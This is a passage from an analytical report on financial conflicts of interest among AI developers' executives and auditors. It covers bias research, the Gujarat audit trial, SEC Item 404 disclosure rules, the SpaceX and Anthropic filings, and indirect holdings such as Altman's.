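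Lawmakers have begun to reduce this discretion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists new US laws and bills. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. California has created an official status for evaluators but does not require developers to use them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. These measures weaken the premise somewhat, but an audit once or twice a year would still leave most decisions about releases and pauses to the company.

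### A hypothetical pause

A made-up example helps to show how large the incentive could be. Suppose an executive of an AI developer owns a third of a supplier worth $6 billion. The two companies are negotiating a contract that would raise the supplier's value to $9 billion, so the executive would gain $1 billion if they signed it. They have an 80% chance of signing. Safety staff then propose a pause in training, which would make the developer less certain of its needs and cut the chance to 60%. The pause would cost the executive, in expectation,

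(80% − 60%) × $1 billion = $200 million.

Recusal from the contract would not remove this cost, because the pause is a separate decision.

Now suppose the executive also owns $30 billion of the developer's stock, and the pause would lower its price by 2%. The executive would lose $600 million, three times as much. Critics of disclosure rules could fairly ask why anyone should look for undisclosed holdings when a larger incentive is already known. Delaware law doesn't even treat owning such stock, by itself, as a conflict of interest for directors of a public benefit corporation.

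The objection is strong for founders who own a lot of their company. It is weaker for Altman, who has no direct equity in OpenAI. He has also said that commercial pressure should not decide these matters. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety must determine how fast the company moves. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) quotes him citing the work needed on "safety and alignment" as a reason not to list the company's shares in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that he told Vanity Fair that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls". These statements are some evidence that he would accept losses for OpenAI's shareholders. But he has little OpenAI stock to lose, and the statements do not address what he would do if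 caution threatened the value of Helion.

A second reply to the objection is that owning the developer's stock also gives people a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose that skipping the pause risks an accident that would end the contract talks and halve the value of the developer's stock, and that pausing would certainly prevent it. An executive who cared only about money would favour the pause if the accident were likely enough.

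| What the executive owns | Cost of the pause | Cost of the accident | The pause pays if the accident is likelier than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier stake only | $200 million | $800 million | 25% |
| Developer stock only | $600 million | $15 billion | 4% |
| Both | $800 million | $15.8 billion | About 5% |

(The accident costs the supplier's owner $800 million because it removes an 80% chance of gaining $1 billion.)

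With the supplier stake alone, the executive would lose money by pausing unless the accident had at least a 25% chance of happening. Few people outside the company would accept that risk, and most of the developer's stockholders would not want to either, since they would lose far more from the accident than from the pause. For an executive who also holds a lot of developer stock, adding the supplier stake raises the threshold only from 4% to about 5%. On these numbers, hidden holdings matter a great deal only for leaders with little equity in the developer.

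The result depends heavily on how much an accident would hurt the stock. If the stock price fell by only 5%, the stockholder's threshold would rise from 4% to 40%, and the obvious incentive, from ordinary equity, would be the more dangerous one. The drop could be this small if the accident mostly harmed outsiders and had few consequences for the company. A policy that covered cross-holdings but ignored ordinary equity would therefore miss a large part of the problem.

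### Whether interests sway honest people

Few executives would deliberately do this calculation, but the argument holds as long as an interest can affect how strong the case for a pause seems to them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction," in which conflicts of interest gradually compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

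Three of the researchers, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, tested the idea in experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). In the first, they gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that they were working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

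This difference is modest, but the cases were hypothetical and nobody's income depended on the answers. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because they had come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" before starting. When they had to give their own figures, the auditors working for the company also favoured it, though this difference was not statistically significant.

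The second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. Its 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent advising each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They had reason to be accurate, because their clients never saw this estimate and they earned a bonus if it was close to the valuation of eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

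The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. These results cast doubt on executives' claims that they would notice if an investment were affecting their judgment.

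The second experiment complicates the argument about holdings. Some agents got a flat fee, some got more if their client did well in the negotiation, and some could hope for future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. Agents with a flat fee were biased too, so the bias seems to have come from being on somebody's side.

The agents' results don't establish that money has no effect. There were only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of role and pay, and the sums were a few dollars. The buyers and sellers resemble shareholders more closely, because their own earnings depended on the price. In the third experiment, they too were rewarded for accurate private estimates. Sellers estimated $18.4 million and buyers $11.0 million, a wider gap than the one between their agents ($16.5 million and $11.3 million). The experiment can't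 separate the effect of the money from the effect of the role, but in real companies the two usually occur together.

If taking sides biases people more than money does, a long chairmanship could bias someone as much as the shares that go with it. Since leaving Helion's board, Altman no longer has to defend the company's interests, but he probably still sees fusion from its point of view, and selling his shares might not change that. A passive investor who has never met a startup's founders may be less biased than the size of the investment suggests.

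### Evidence from pollution audits and drug trials

Laboratory experiments involve small sums and short relationships. In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm that they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

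- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements at the same plants showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all the pollutants, and the factories polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people.

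The trial is strong evidence that testers who depend on the companies they test can fail badly, but weaker evidence that dependence biases honest judgment. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. Some auditors were probably inventing their numbers, which is fraud and has little to do with unconscious bias. The researchers also introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditor, and how much from the surprise checks.

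There is more evidence from medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to show that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

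Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers unaware of who gets which treatment), so a reviewer looking for bad methods might have missed the bias. The findings on harms, the closest parallel to AI safety, were inconclusive. Only four papers covered harms, and the plausible rate for sponsored studies ranged from well below that of other studies to nearly three times as high.

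Companies may sponsor studies of products they already expect to succeed, which would make the results better without any bias. Cochrane nevertheless concluded that an industry bias exists. However, sponsorship by a manufacturer differs from a personal shareholding because the sponsor may run the study itself.

This research makes it likely that a large stake would affect some executives' judgment, but gives little indication of how much. There appears to be no documented case in which an outside holding changed a safety decision at an AI company. The Musk trial produced a list of Altman's interests and details of commercial deals, but no evidence that a holding had delayed a test or hurried a release. This lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because companies rarely publish their deliberations about safety and executives rarely publish their investments. Unconscious bias may also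 leave no trace in emails or memos. For now, the claim that holdings affect AI safety decisions rests on analogy with accountants, auditors and drug companies.

### Holdings in the firms that test AI

The analogy is closest for AI evaluators, who usually work on terms set by the developer. Kalkar and colleagues write that when companies can shop around for an evaluator, evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. They compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate body to collect money from AI companies, choose the evaluators and pay them, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

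Personal holdings make the problem worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own equity in frontier AI companies, often because they used to work there. Banning all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. The paper proposes that lead auditors should own no direct equity in the company they audit, while others on the team could keep theirs if they disclose it. It also suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, so some could not obey an immediate ban on holdings. Kalkar and colleagues favour recusal for anyone who owns equity in the company under evaluation or has an immediate family member who does.

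These proposals mostly concern evaluators who own part of a developer. A similar conflict would arise if an executive of the developer owned part of an evaluator. The executive would profit from hiring the firm, and its staff would know that a bad report could upset one of their owners. The Illinois law requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers they audit. But if a developer's chief executive privately owned a tenth of an audit firm, the developer itself might have no financial tie to the firm, and the question of independence might never come up.

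Shareholdings are only one way to influence a tester. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence to include freedom from undue influence by whoever provides the computing power and model access that an evaluation needs. A tester with no financial ties to a developer may still avoid criticism that could lead to it losing access to the next model. In the 12 African evaluation projects the paper covers, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources were at most partly independent. A register of executives' investments would not reveal this kind of dependence.

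This literature is mainly about how to design safeguards. It contains no estimate like the Gujarat figures of how much a financial tie changes an AI evaluator's findings. A study to produce one seems feasible, since a research funder could pay a second team to repeat a sample of the evaluations that developers commission and compare the results.

### Whether others could correct for a hidden interest

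People can't allow for an interest they don't know about, but they may not need to if they can check the decision itself. The surprise measurements in Gujarat could expose a false report without anyone knowing who owned what. If independent experts could establish in the same way that a model was safe, the executive's investments would hardly matter.

Outsiders can check the answers to some questions about AI, such as whether a model will give instructions for making a weapon. Whether to pause is more often a close call between an uncertain danger and the drawbacks of delay, with no set threshold like a legal limit on particulates. When others cannot check an answer, they have to rely more on the person who gives it, so it helps to know what that person stands to gain.

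It also helps directors to know the type of holding, because hearing only that a colleague "invests in AI" doesn't tell them whether to suspect too little caution or too much. They have reason to look more closely at the colleague's arguments against a pause if the holding is in a supplier, and at arguments for a pause if it is in a rival.

The remaining objection is that people who know about an interest may still not correct for it adequately. The agents in the valuation experiments knew which side they were on and had money at stake, but they failed to correct their own estimates. Listeners may do no better at correcting for someone else's bias, which experiments on disclosure have tested directly. Unlike these agents, a board can give the decision to someone else. If the directors know that the chief executive has a large stake in a supplier, they can ask a person without one to recommend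 whether to pause. They would need to know about the stake before the safety question arises, even if the supplier has not yet signed a contract.

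## Related-party transactions: what securities law makes companies publish

A private company's board relies largely on executives to tell it about their outside stakes. Once a company sells shares to the public, federal law also requires it to publish its related-party transactions. These are deals between the company and one of its insiders, a large shareholder, their close family, or a firm in which one of them has an interest. SpaceX and Anthropic both went through this process in 2026, and their filings show what the rules reveal and what they miss.

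### What Item 404 requires

The main rule is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's catalogue of what companies must include in their filings. Under the text in eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, a company has to describe any deal since the start of its last fiscal year, or any deal it currently proposes, that meets three conditions:

- The company takes part in it.
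- The amount involved exceeds $120,000.
- A related person has a "direct or indirect material interest" in it.

Related persons are directors, executive officers, anyone who owns more than five percent of a class of the company's voting shares, and close relatives of any of these people. Executive officers are the president, the heads of the main business units and others who make company policy. Loans and guarantees count as transactions. For a lease, the amount involved is the total of all the payments due.

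The company must name the person, explain their interest in the deal, and estimate the dollar value of both the deal and the person's share in it. It calculates that share without regard to profit or loss, so readers learn how much money changes hands but not whether the insider got a good price.

Under the Supreme Court's general test in securities cases, an interest is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company applies the test first, so if it wrongly decides that an interest is immaterial, outsiders may never hear of the deal.

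The rule exempts some large interests. A company need not report a deal if competitive bids set the price, or if the insider's firm is a public utility that charges rates fixed by law. Some stakes under ten percent are also exempt. The bidding exception makes sense if the worry is that the company will overpay, but less so if an executive who owns part of a chip maker helped write the specifications, because they could rule out every other bidder even if the auction itself was fair.

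A prospectus must cover related-party transactions from two more fiscal years than an annual filing. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus went back to January 1, 2023. The longer period makes it harder for a company to avoid disclosing awkward arrangements by ending them shortly before it lists. Once the company is listed, a deal signed soon after one annual filing can take about a year to appear in the next, unless it is important enough to require a separate announcement.

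Item 404 also requires a company to describe how it reviews and approves related-party transactions, and to identify any reported transaction that its policy did not cover or that did not follow the policy. The company does not have to say whether the insider stayed out of the decision.

The $120,000 threshold is tiny for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. It used to be $60,000, according to Posner's *New SEC interps regarding Reg S-K, Item 404*, and it may rise again. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested either a higher threshold or "a more principles-based approach to materiality", according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure*. A higher threshold would spare investors many minor disclosures about aircraft and office rent. But insiders can't argue with a fixed number, whereas a general materiality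 test would give more discretion to the companies whose executives have the conflicts. It could also exempt small contracts from disclosure even when they matter for reasons other than money, such as a contract to test a model for a fee.

### The accounts, the stock exchange and liability

Companies also disclose related-party deals in their financial statements. The American accounting standard, ASC 850, requires notes on material deals that describe the relationship, the amounts, and what each side still owes. IAS 24, its counterpart in the international standards that most other countries use, also requires companies to report the total pay of their senior managers. Both standards bar a company from stating that a deal was on terms unrelated parties would have accepted unless it can substantiate the claim.

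The accounting standards also apply to private companies that prepare accounts under them. OpenAI's investors may therefore see notes about its insiders' deals that the public does not.

Item 404 and the accounting standards only require companies to describe related-party transactions. Stock exchanges also require a review. Nasdaq, where both SpaceX and Anthropic trade, requires a company's audit committee or another independent body of the board to review these transactions for conflicts of interest. Controlled companies, which include both companies, are not exempt.

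Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, included a false statement of a material fact or left out one that the law required. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A broader rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, also covers private share sales, but investors must prove intent or recklessness. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main part of that rule unless the omission made a statement misleading. A private AI company that tells investors nothing about its executives' deals is therefore safer from lawsuits than one that gives an incomplete account.

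The SEC can also bring cases. It acted against the ride-hailing company Lyft over a shareholder's sale of shares to an investment vehicle affiliated with one of Lyft's directors. Lyft was not a party to the sale, but the SEC decided that it was a participant because it had helped negotiate the contract and obtained provisions it wanted, according to Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024). The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that helps its chief executive's energy startup win a contract with a data centre owner, even if the developer signs nothing.

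### SpaceX and its director's leases

Much of what SpaceX disclosed about Elon Musk's companies was new to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before its shares began trading, lists dozens of payments, and these are among the main ones.

| Other party | Link to SpaceX | Deal | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valor Equity Partners | Its founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director | Three leases of computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary | $20.2 billion over the life of the leases |
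| Tesla | Musk is chief executive and owns about 20% | Purchases by xAI | $506 million in 2025 |
| Tesla | As above | Purchases by the rest of SpaceX | $147 million in 2025 |
| A security company | Musk owns it | Protection for Musk | $4 million in 2025 |
| Musk Industries | Musk owns it | Rent for property that xAI uses | $2 million in 2025 |

xAI's purchases from Tesla were mostly Megapacks, large batteries for its data centres. SpaceX's own purchases included $131 million of Cybertrucks at the suggested retail price, according to The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links*, a Reuters story about the first version of the filing. That sum would buy more than 1,000 of them.

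The leases are by far the largest item. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, which came to $885 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX accounts for at least some of the arrangement as a "failed sale-leaseback". In a normal sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. Here, the xAI subsidiary kept effective control of the chips, so SpaceX records the money from Valor as a loan. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reports that this put about $9 billion of debt to Valor on the balance sheet. She infers that the auditor, PwC, forced SpaceX to record it. That is possible, but the accounting would be the same if SpaceX had applied the standard on its own.

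In Roytburg's article, two governance experts criticised the leases. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors called them the worst related-party deal she had seen in four decades. Robert Willens of Columbia Business School noted that SpaceX described the terms of its agreements with Tesla as "no less favorable" than an unrelated party would have offered, but did not say the same about Valor. He thought the omission might mean that Valor got better terms than an unrelated party would have. Neither Valor nor SpaceX responded to Fortune's request for comment.

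The missing sentence is weaker evidence than Willens suggests. Companies may make such a claim only if they can support it, which is easy for trucks sold at list price but hard for a $7 billion chip lease to a heavily indebted startup. xAI was paying 12.5% interest on its secured notes, so any lender would probably have charged it a lot. The sentence is also missing from the description of xAI's purchases from Tesla, which were more than three times as large as the purchases the sentence does cover. Readers therefore can't tell whether Musk's AI business paid a fair price for most of what it bought from insiders.

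Gracias's own shares in SpaceX do little to remove the conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) put the economic stake he controls through various funds at 4%. If SpaceX overpaid Valor by $100, those funds' SpaceX shares would lose about $4 in value, while Valor would gain $100. Gracias's own gain would depend on his share of each fund, and SpaceX doesn't separately disclose his interest in the leases.

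Both experts also found it notable that the prospectus did not disclose whether Gracias had recused himself. The June amendment's section on related persons doesn't disclose this either. But the first two leases date from October 2025 and January 2026, when xAI was still a separate company, and SpaceX took them over when it bought xAI in February. SpaceX's board probably had a direct say only over the third lease, signed in April, and over the purchase of xAI. SpaceX describes a written policy under which the audit committee approves related-party deals and a conflicted member may neither deliberate nor vote, but the policy was to take effect only with the offering, after all the leases had been signed.

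Musk was also on both sides of SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which valued xAI at $250 billion, more than ten times the total of the Valor leases. The related-person section mentions the purchase in a short note, which gives no price and explains only that the list includes contracts xAI already had when it was bought. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that the prospectus left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders soon after the deal. The group argued that investors needed to know this to judge whether xAI had kept its value (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about the company's governance. SpaceX did not immediately comment.

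### Musk's freedom to compete

The risk factors in the prospectus describe some of its most important conflicts, which are not transactions. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to own businesses that compete with the company and to do business with its customers and suppliers. He may also direct business opportunities to his other companies, and SpaceX warns that it might never find out. The charter makes an exception for opportunities that reach him expressly and solely in his role at SpaceX, but because he runs several technology companies, an opportunity could rarely be said to reach him in only that role.

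This matters for AI because Tesla develops it too. Tesla and SpaceX are working together on Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do the work of a software company, and on Terafab, a chip factory that Musk announced as a $25 billion project. They have not settled the financial terms or who will own the technology, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*. Musk owns a far larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he has a personal interest in how the two divide the proceeds. Item 404 covers proposed deals, but a company can't put a dollar value on terms that have not been set, and neither project appears in the list of related-person transactions.

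SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so its shareholders can do little with what they learn from its disclosures. Delaware law protects an insider's deal if informed, disinterested people approve it or if it is fair. In Texas, directors and officers of a listed company are not liable merely because they had an interest in a deal. A shareholder has to prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Insiders therefore have less reason to tell the board about their interests.

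Shareholders who want to sue on SpaceX's behalf must also own 3% of its shares, which would have cost about $53 billion at the expected offering price of $135. The bylaws require disputes, including claims under securities law, to go to a Texas business court or to arbitration, and they bar class actions unless the company agrees. SpaceX acknowledges that courts might not enforce all of these provisions. The SEC can still punish a false prospectus. Investors can decline to buy the shares, but those who do buy cannot outvote Musk, who controls more than 80% of the votes.

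### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

Anthropic's filing raises a different issue because several companies that sell it computing power also finance it. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that three makers of memory and other chips had joined its latest funding round as "strategic infrastructure partners". *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes closer ties, shown in the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus.

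| Company | What it supplies | How it finances Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | Chips, on a lease | Up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent; bought shares in November 2026 |
| Google | Computing capacity, using chips it develops with Broadcom | $30 billion of funding that it can tie to revenue targets; bought shares in November 2026 |
| Amazon | Up to five gigawatts of computing capacity | $5 billion in the May round; its stake may not exceed 12% |
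| Micron | Memory chips | Invested in May and November 2026 |
| Samsung and SK hynix | Memory chips | Invested in May 2026 |

An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for leased equipment. Anthropic can cover the fee by issuing Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, and it receives no cash in return. A note carries 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At the 9% rate, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year. Broadcom, a shareholder in Anthropic, is therefore also its lender and leases equipment to it.

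These sums reflect only part of the company's dependence on suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cites $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure from the filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Funding that depends on revenue could affect decisions about safety. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed a revenue target, it might lose money it was counting on from Google, a competitor. The pressure is probably mild for now. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz, and received another $91.6 billion from the offering. Outsiders can't judge how close Anthropic is to the targets because it redacted them from the published contract. The SEC allows this for information that a company treats as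 confidential and considers immaterial.

Item 404 may not apply to some of these investors. Shareholders become related persons by owning more than five percent of a class of *voting* shares. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to strategic business partners. A supplier that holds only Class N shares could own a tenth of the company without that stake making it a related person. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably is a related person, because it controls a class of shares that elects directors, even though those shares carry no right to profits. The rule is meant to expose people who might use their votes to extract favours, but a company can also depend on a supplier that has no vote.

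The public learned the terms of the Broadcom notes because a separate rule makes companies file their material contracts. At the November offering, the suppliers paid the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) had set for the public, so they got no discount for being business partners.

The exhibits about Anthropic's own insiders are more routine. They cover directors' pay, severance, protection against lawsuits, a donation-matching programme, and proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote two charities' shares. The supplier contracts don't show whether any executive or director personally owns shares in Broadcom or Google. An ordinary investor's holding in companies that large would be far below ten percent, so disclosures under Item 404 wouldn't normally show it either.

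### What OpenAI would have to publish

OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. If the company publishes a prospectus in 2027 and its fiscal year is the calendar year, the list of related-party transactions must go back to January 1, 2024. That period would include the content deal with Reddit, both agreements with Helion, the purchase of Software Applications, and the last months in which Sam Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. If OpenAI waited until 2028, the list would no longer have to include transactions from 2024 unless they were still in force.

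Altman's stake in Helion clearly gives him an interest in its agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI has not yet bought any power, so it could argue that the agreements do not exceed the rule's $120,000 threshold. That argument would be weak if the agreements commit OpenAI to buy anything. Omitting the stake would also be unwise, since investors already know about it and would ask why it was missing. The rule's treatment of smaller stakes could exclude several of Altman's other investments from disclosure, including his shares in Cerebras.

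A prospectus would therefore confirm and put numbers on the deals raised in the Musk trial, but might add little about the rest of Altman's portfolio. The public would also have little time to scrutinize it before trading began. Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after it published its prospectus, and SpaceX's 23 days after. Fund managers can read a long filing in that time, but a regulator or a court could hardly investigate a suspicious deal.

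### Where the rules stop

These rules have worked reasonably well for showing investors where insiders might be taking the company's money. They are much less useful for finding out who might have a private interest in a decision about safety. An example is what a frontier AI developer would have to report under Item 404 if its shares were listed.

| Situation | Would the developer have to report it? |
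| --- | --- |
| It signs a $50 million contract with a power startup, a third of which belongs to its chief executive | Yes, unless competitive bids set the price |
| The chief executive owns the same stake, but the two companies have no dealings | No |
| It abandons a pause in training that would have reduced its need for the startup's power | No, because the decision is not a deal with the startup |
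| It delays a model, and a director who has invested in a rival gains | No |
| It pays $100,000 to a safety tester that a director half owns | No, because the fee is below the threshold |
| It buys chips from a firm that its head of research half owns | Only if the head of research is an executive officer or director |

The payment to the tester shows that a contract's size can be a poor measure of its importance. Testing a model might cost less than running it for a day, yet the result could determine whether millions of people get access to a dangerous system. If the tester accepted early access to the model instead of payment, there might be no dollar amount to report. A higher threshold of the kind Uyeda suggested would widen this gap in disclosure.

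Other disclosure duties might fill some of this gap, since a prospectus must include any material facts needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. But materiality depends on what matters to investors. For uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is against how large its effect on the company would be. For example, a rushed release might have a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the developer $50 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. The expected loss to the company is $500 million, which is 0.05% of its value if it is worth $1 trillion. The expected loss to others is $10 billion, twenty times as much, but investors would count it only to the extent that lawsuits, regulation or lost customers make the company pay for it.

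A developer's own promises can make the law cover more of these facts. If it tells investors that independent experts test its models, and its chief executive secretly owns part of the testing firm, the statement may be misleading regardless of the size of the fee. A public benefit corporation that sells its shares partly on its commitment to safety would find it especially hard to argue that no reasonable investor would care. But this protection depends on what the company chooses to claim, and it could reduce its legal risk by removing the word "independent".

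## Indirect interests: funds, family, board seats and donated shares

An indirect interest is one that a person holds through a relative, fund, trust or company. Wealthy people rarely hold all their investments in their own names. When Reddit filed to list its shares in 2024, for example, Sam Altman's stake belonged to several entities affiliated with him, including funds he managed. A disclosure rule that ignores indirect interests is easy to avoid, because anyone can set up a company to hold their shares. But if the rule covers every indirect interest, however remote, it will also capture the tiny stakes in listed companies that people hold through pension funds.

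US securities law covers more relatives than federal ethics law does, but it exempts many shareholdings and outside board seats. Federal ethics law is far stricter about what officials and their covered relatives own.

### The ten-percent rule

Item 404, the SEC's rule on related-party transactions, applies only if an insider's interest in the deal is material. An instruction to the rule, in the text published by eCFR, lists ties to the other party that do not amount to an indirect material interest:

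- a seat on its board
- shares in it, if all the company's related persons together own less than ten percent
- both a board seat and shares below that limit
- a limited partner's share of a partnership, if related persons together have less than ten percent and the partner holds no other position there

A limited partner puts money into a fund but does not run it. A general partner runs the fund and so cannot use the last exemption. The exemptions apply only if the insider has no other interest in the deal, so an executive who owns 3% of a supplier and would also earn a commission on the contract does not qualify. If an insider owns more than 10%, the company has to judge whether the interest is material.

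Altman's Reddit stake shows how much money the exemption can cover. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024) put it at 8.7% of the outstanding shares, or about 12.2 million. After the listing he would have 9.1% of the votes, according to Fortune (2024). Both figures are below ten percent, although the holding was worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading. OpenAI could therefore probably leave Altman's interest in the Reddit content deal out of a 2027 prospectus. That would change if other OpenAI insiders, large shareholders or their relatives owned another 1.3% of Reddit at the time, because the rule combines all these stakes.

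Outsiders learned the size of the stake because Reddit had to name its largest shareholders when it went public. Private companies such as Helion don't publish such a list, so the rule is weakest for stakes in those companies, which outsiders have no other way to learn about.

The same test gives odd results for Altman's other holdings.

| Company | Value of Altman's stake | Share of the company | Exempt under the ten-percent rule? |
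| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helion | About $1.65 billion in late 2025 | About a third | No |
| Stripe | $633 million at the end of 2025 | Less than 1% | Yes, unless other insiders hold a lot |
| Reddit | More than $600 million at its 2024 listing | 8.7% | Probably |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | Far less than 1% | Yes, unless other insiders hold a lot |

A $200,000 stake in a startup worth $2 million is too large for the exemption because it is a tenth of the company. Percentage ownership is a reasonable measure of control, since someone with less than 1% of Stripe can't make it overcharge OpenAI. But it is a poor measure of temptation, which depends on how much the insider stands to gain and how much that gain matters to them.

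### Stakes inside funds

If an executive is a passive investor who owns 5% of a fund, and the fund owns 40% of a supplier, the executive has an indirect stake of 5% × 40% = 2% in the supplier. The instruction counts indirect ownership but does not specify how to treat someone who manages the fund. Altman's affiliated entities held 8.7% of Reddit, but his own economic share could have been smaller because other people may have put up some of the money.

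Fund managers can also gain more than their share of the money invested. Suppose a fund makes a profit of $100 million on a supplier's shares. Its manager put in 10% of the money and, as is common in venture capital, also takes 20% of the profit. The manager receives $20 million plus a tenth of the remaining $80 million, or $28 million. A board that knew only about the 10% investment would estimate $10 million.

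A passive investor may not know what a fund owns. That makes disclosure harder but the interest less worrying, since people can't favour a company because of a stake they don't know about. The fund manager does know, so it is most important for a rule to cover the manager.

### How federal ethics law treats the same ties

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a government matter that affects their financial interests. The statute, as NIH reproduces it, covers participation through "recommendation, the rendering of advice, investigation, or otherwise". An official who owned a third of Helion could not have recommended it to colleagues, as Altman did to OpenAI's directors in late 2022, even if they had stayed out of the final vote.

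The law also treats the interests of certain other people and organisations as the official's own. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicting Financial Interests* lists the official's spouse, minor children and general partners, any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and any prospective employer the official is negotiating with. The official breaks the law only if they know about the interest.

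Under the ethics rule, an official who sat on Amazon's board would have to stay out of matters affecting Amazon, even without owning any shares. Item 404 would not require an AI developer to report its contracts with Amazon's cloud business merely because one of its directors sat on Amazon's board. Directors owe a duty of loyalty to each company they serve, so the ethics rule seems to reflect their conflicts more accurately.

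Part 2640 of the federal ethics regulations exempts small holdings, which it defines in dollars. As of 2025, an official could act in a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract, while holding up to $15,000 in the parties' publicly traded shares. The limit was $25,000 for listed companies that were affected but were not parties. For broader matters, such as an industry-wide regulation, the limits were $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. Officials could hold any amount in a diversified mutual fund, but only $50,000 in funds concentrated in an affected sector.

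Altman's Reddit holding was about 40,000 times the $15,000 limit. The share limits applied only to publicly traded stock, so even a small stake in Helion would have disqualified an official from a decision about it.

| | Item 404 | Section 208 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relatives | Spouse, children of any age, parents, siblings, in-laws, stepchildren and stepparents, and most others in the household | Spouse and minor children |
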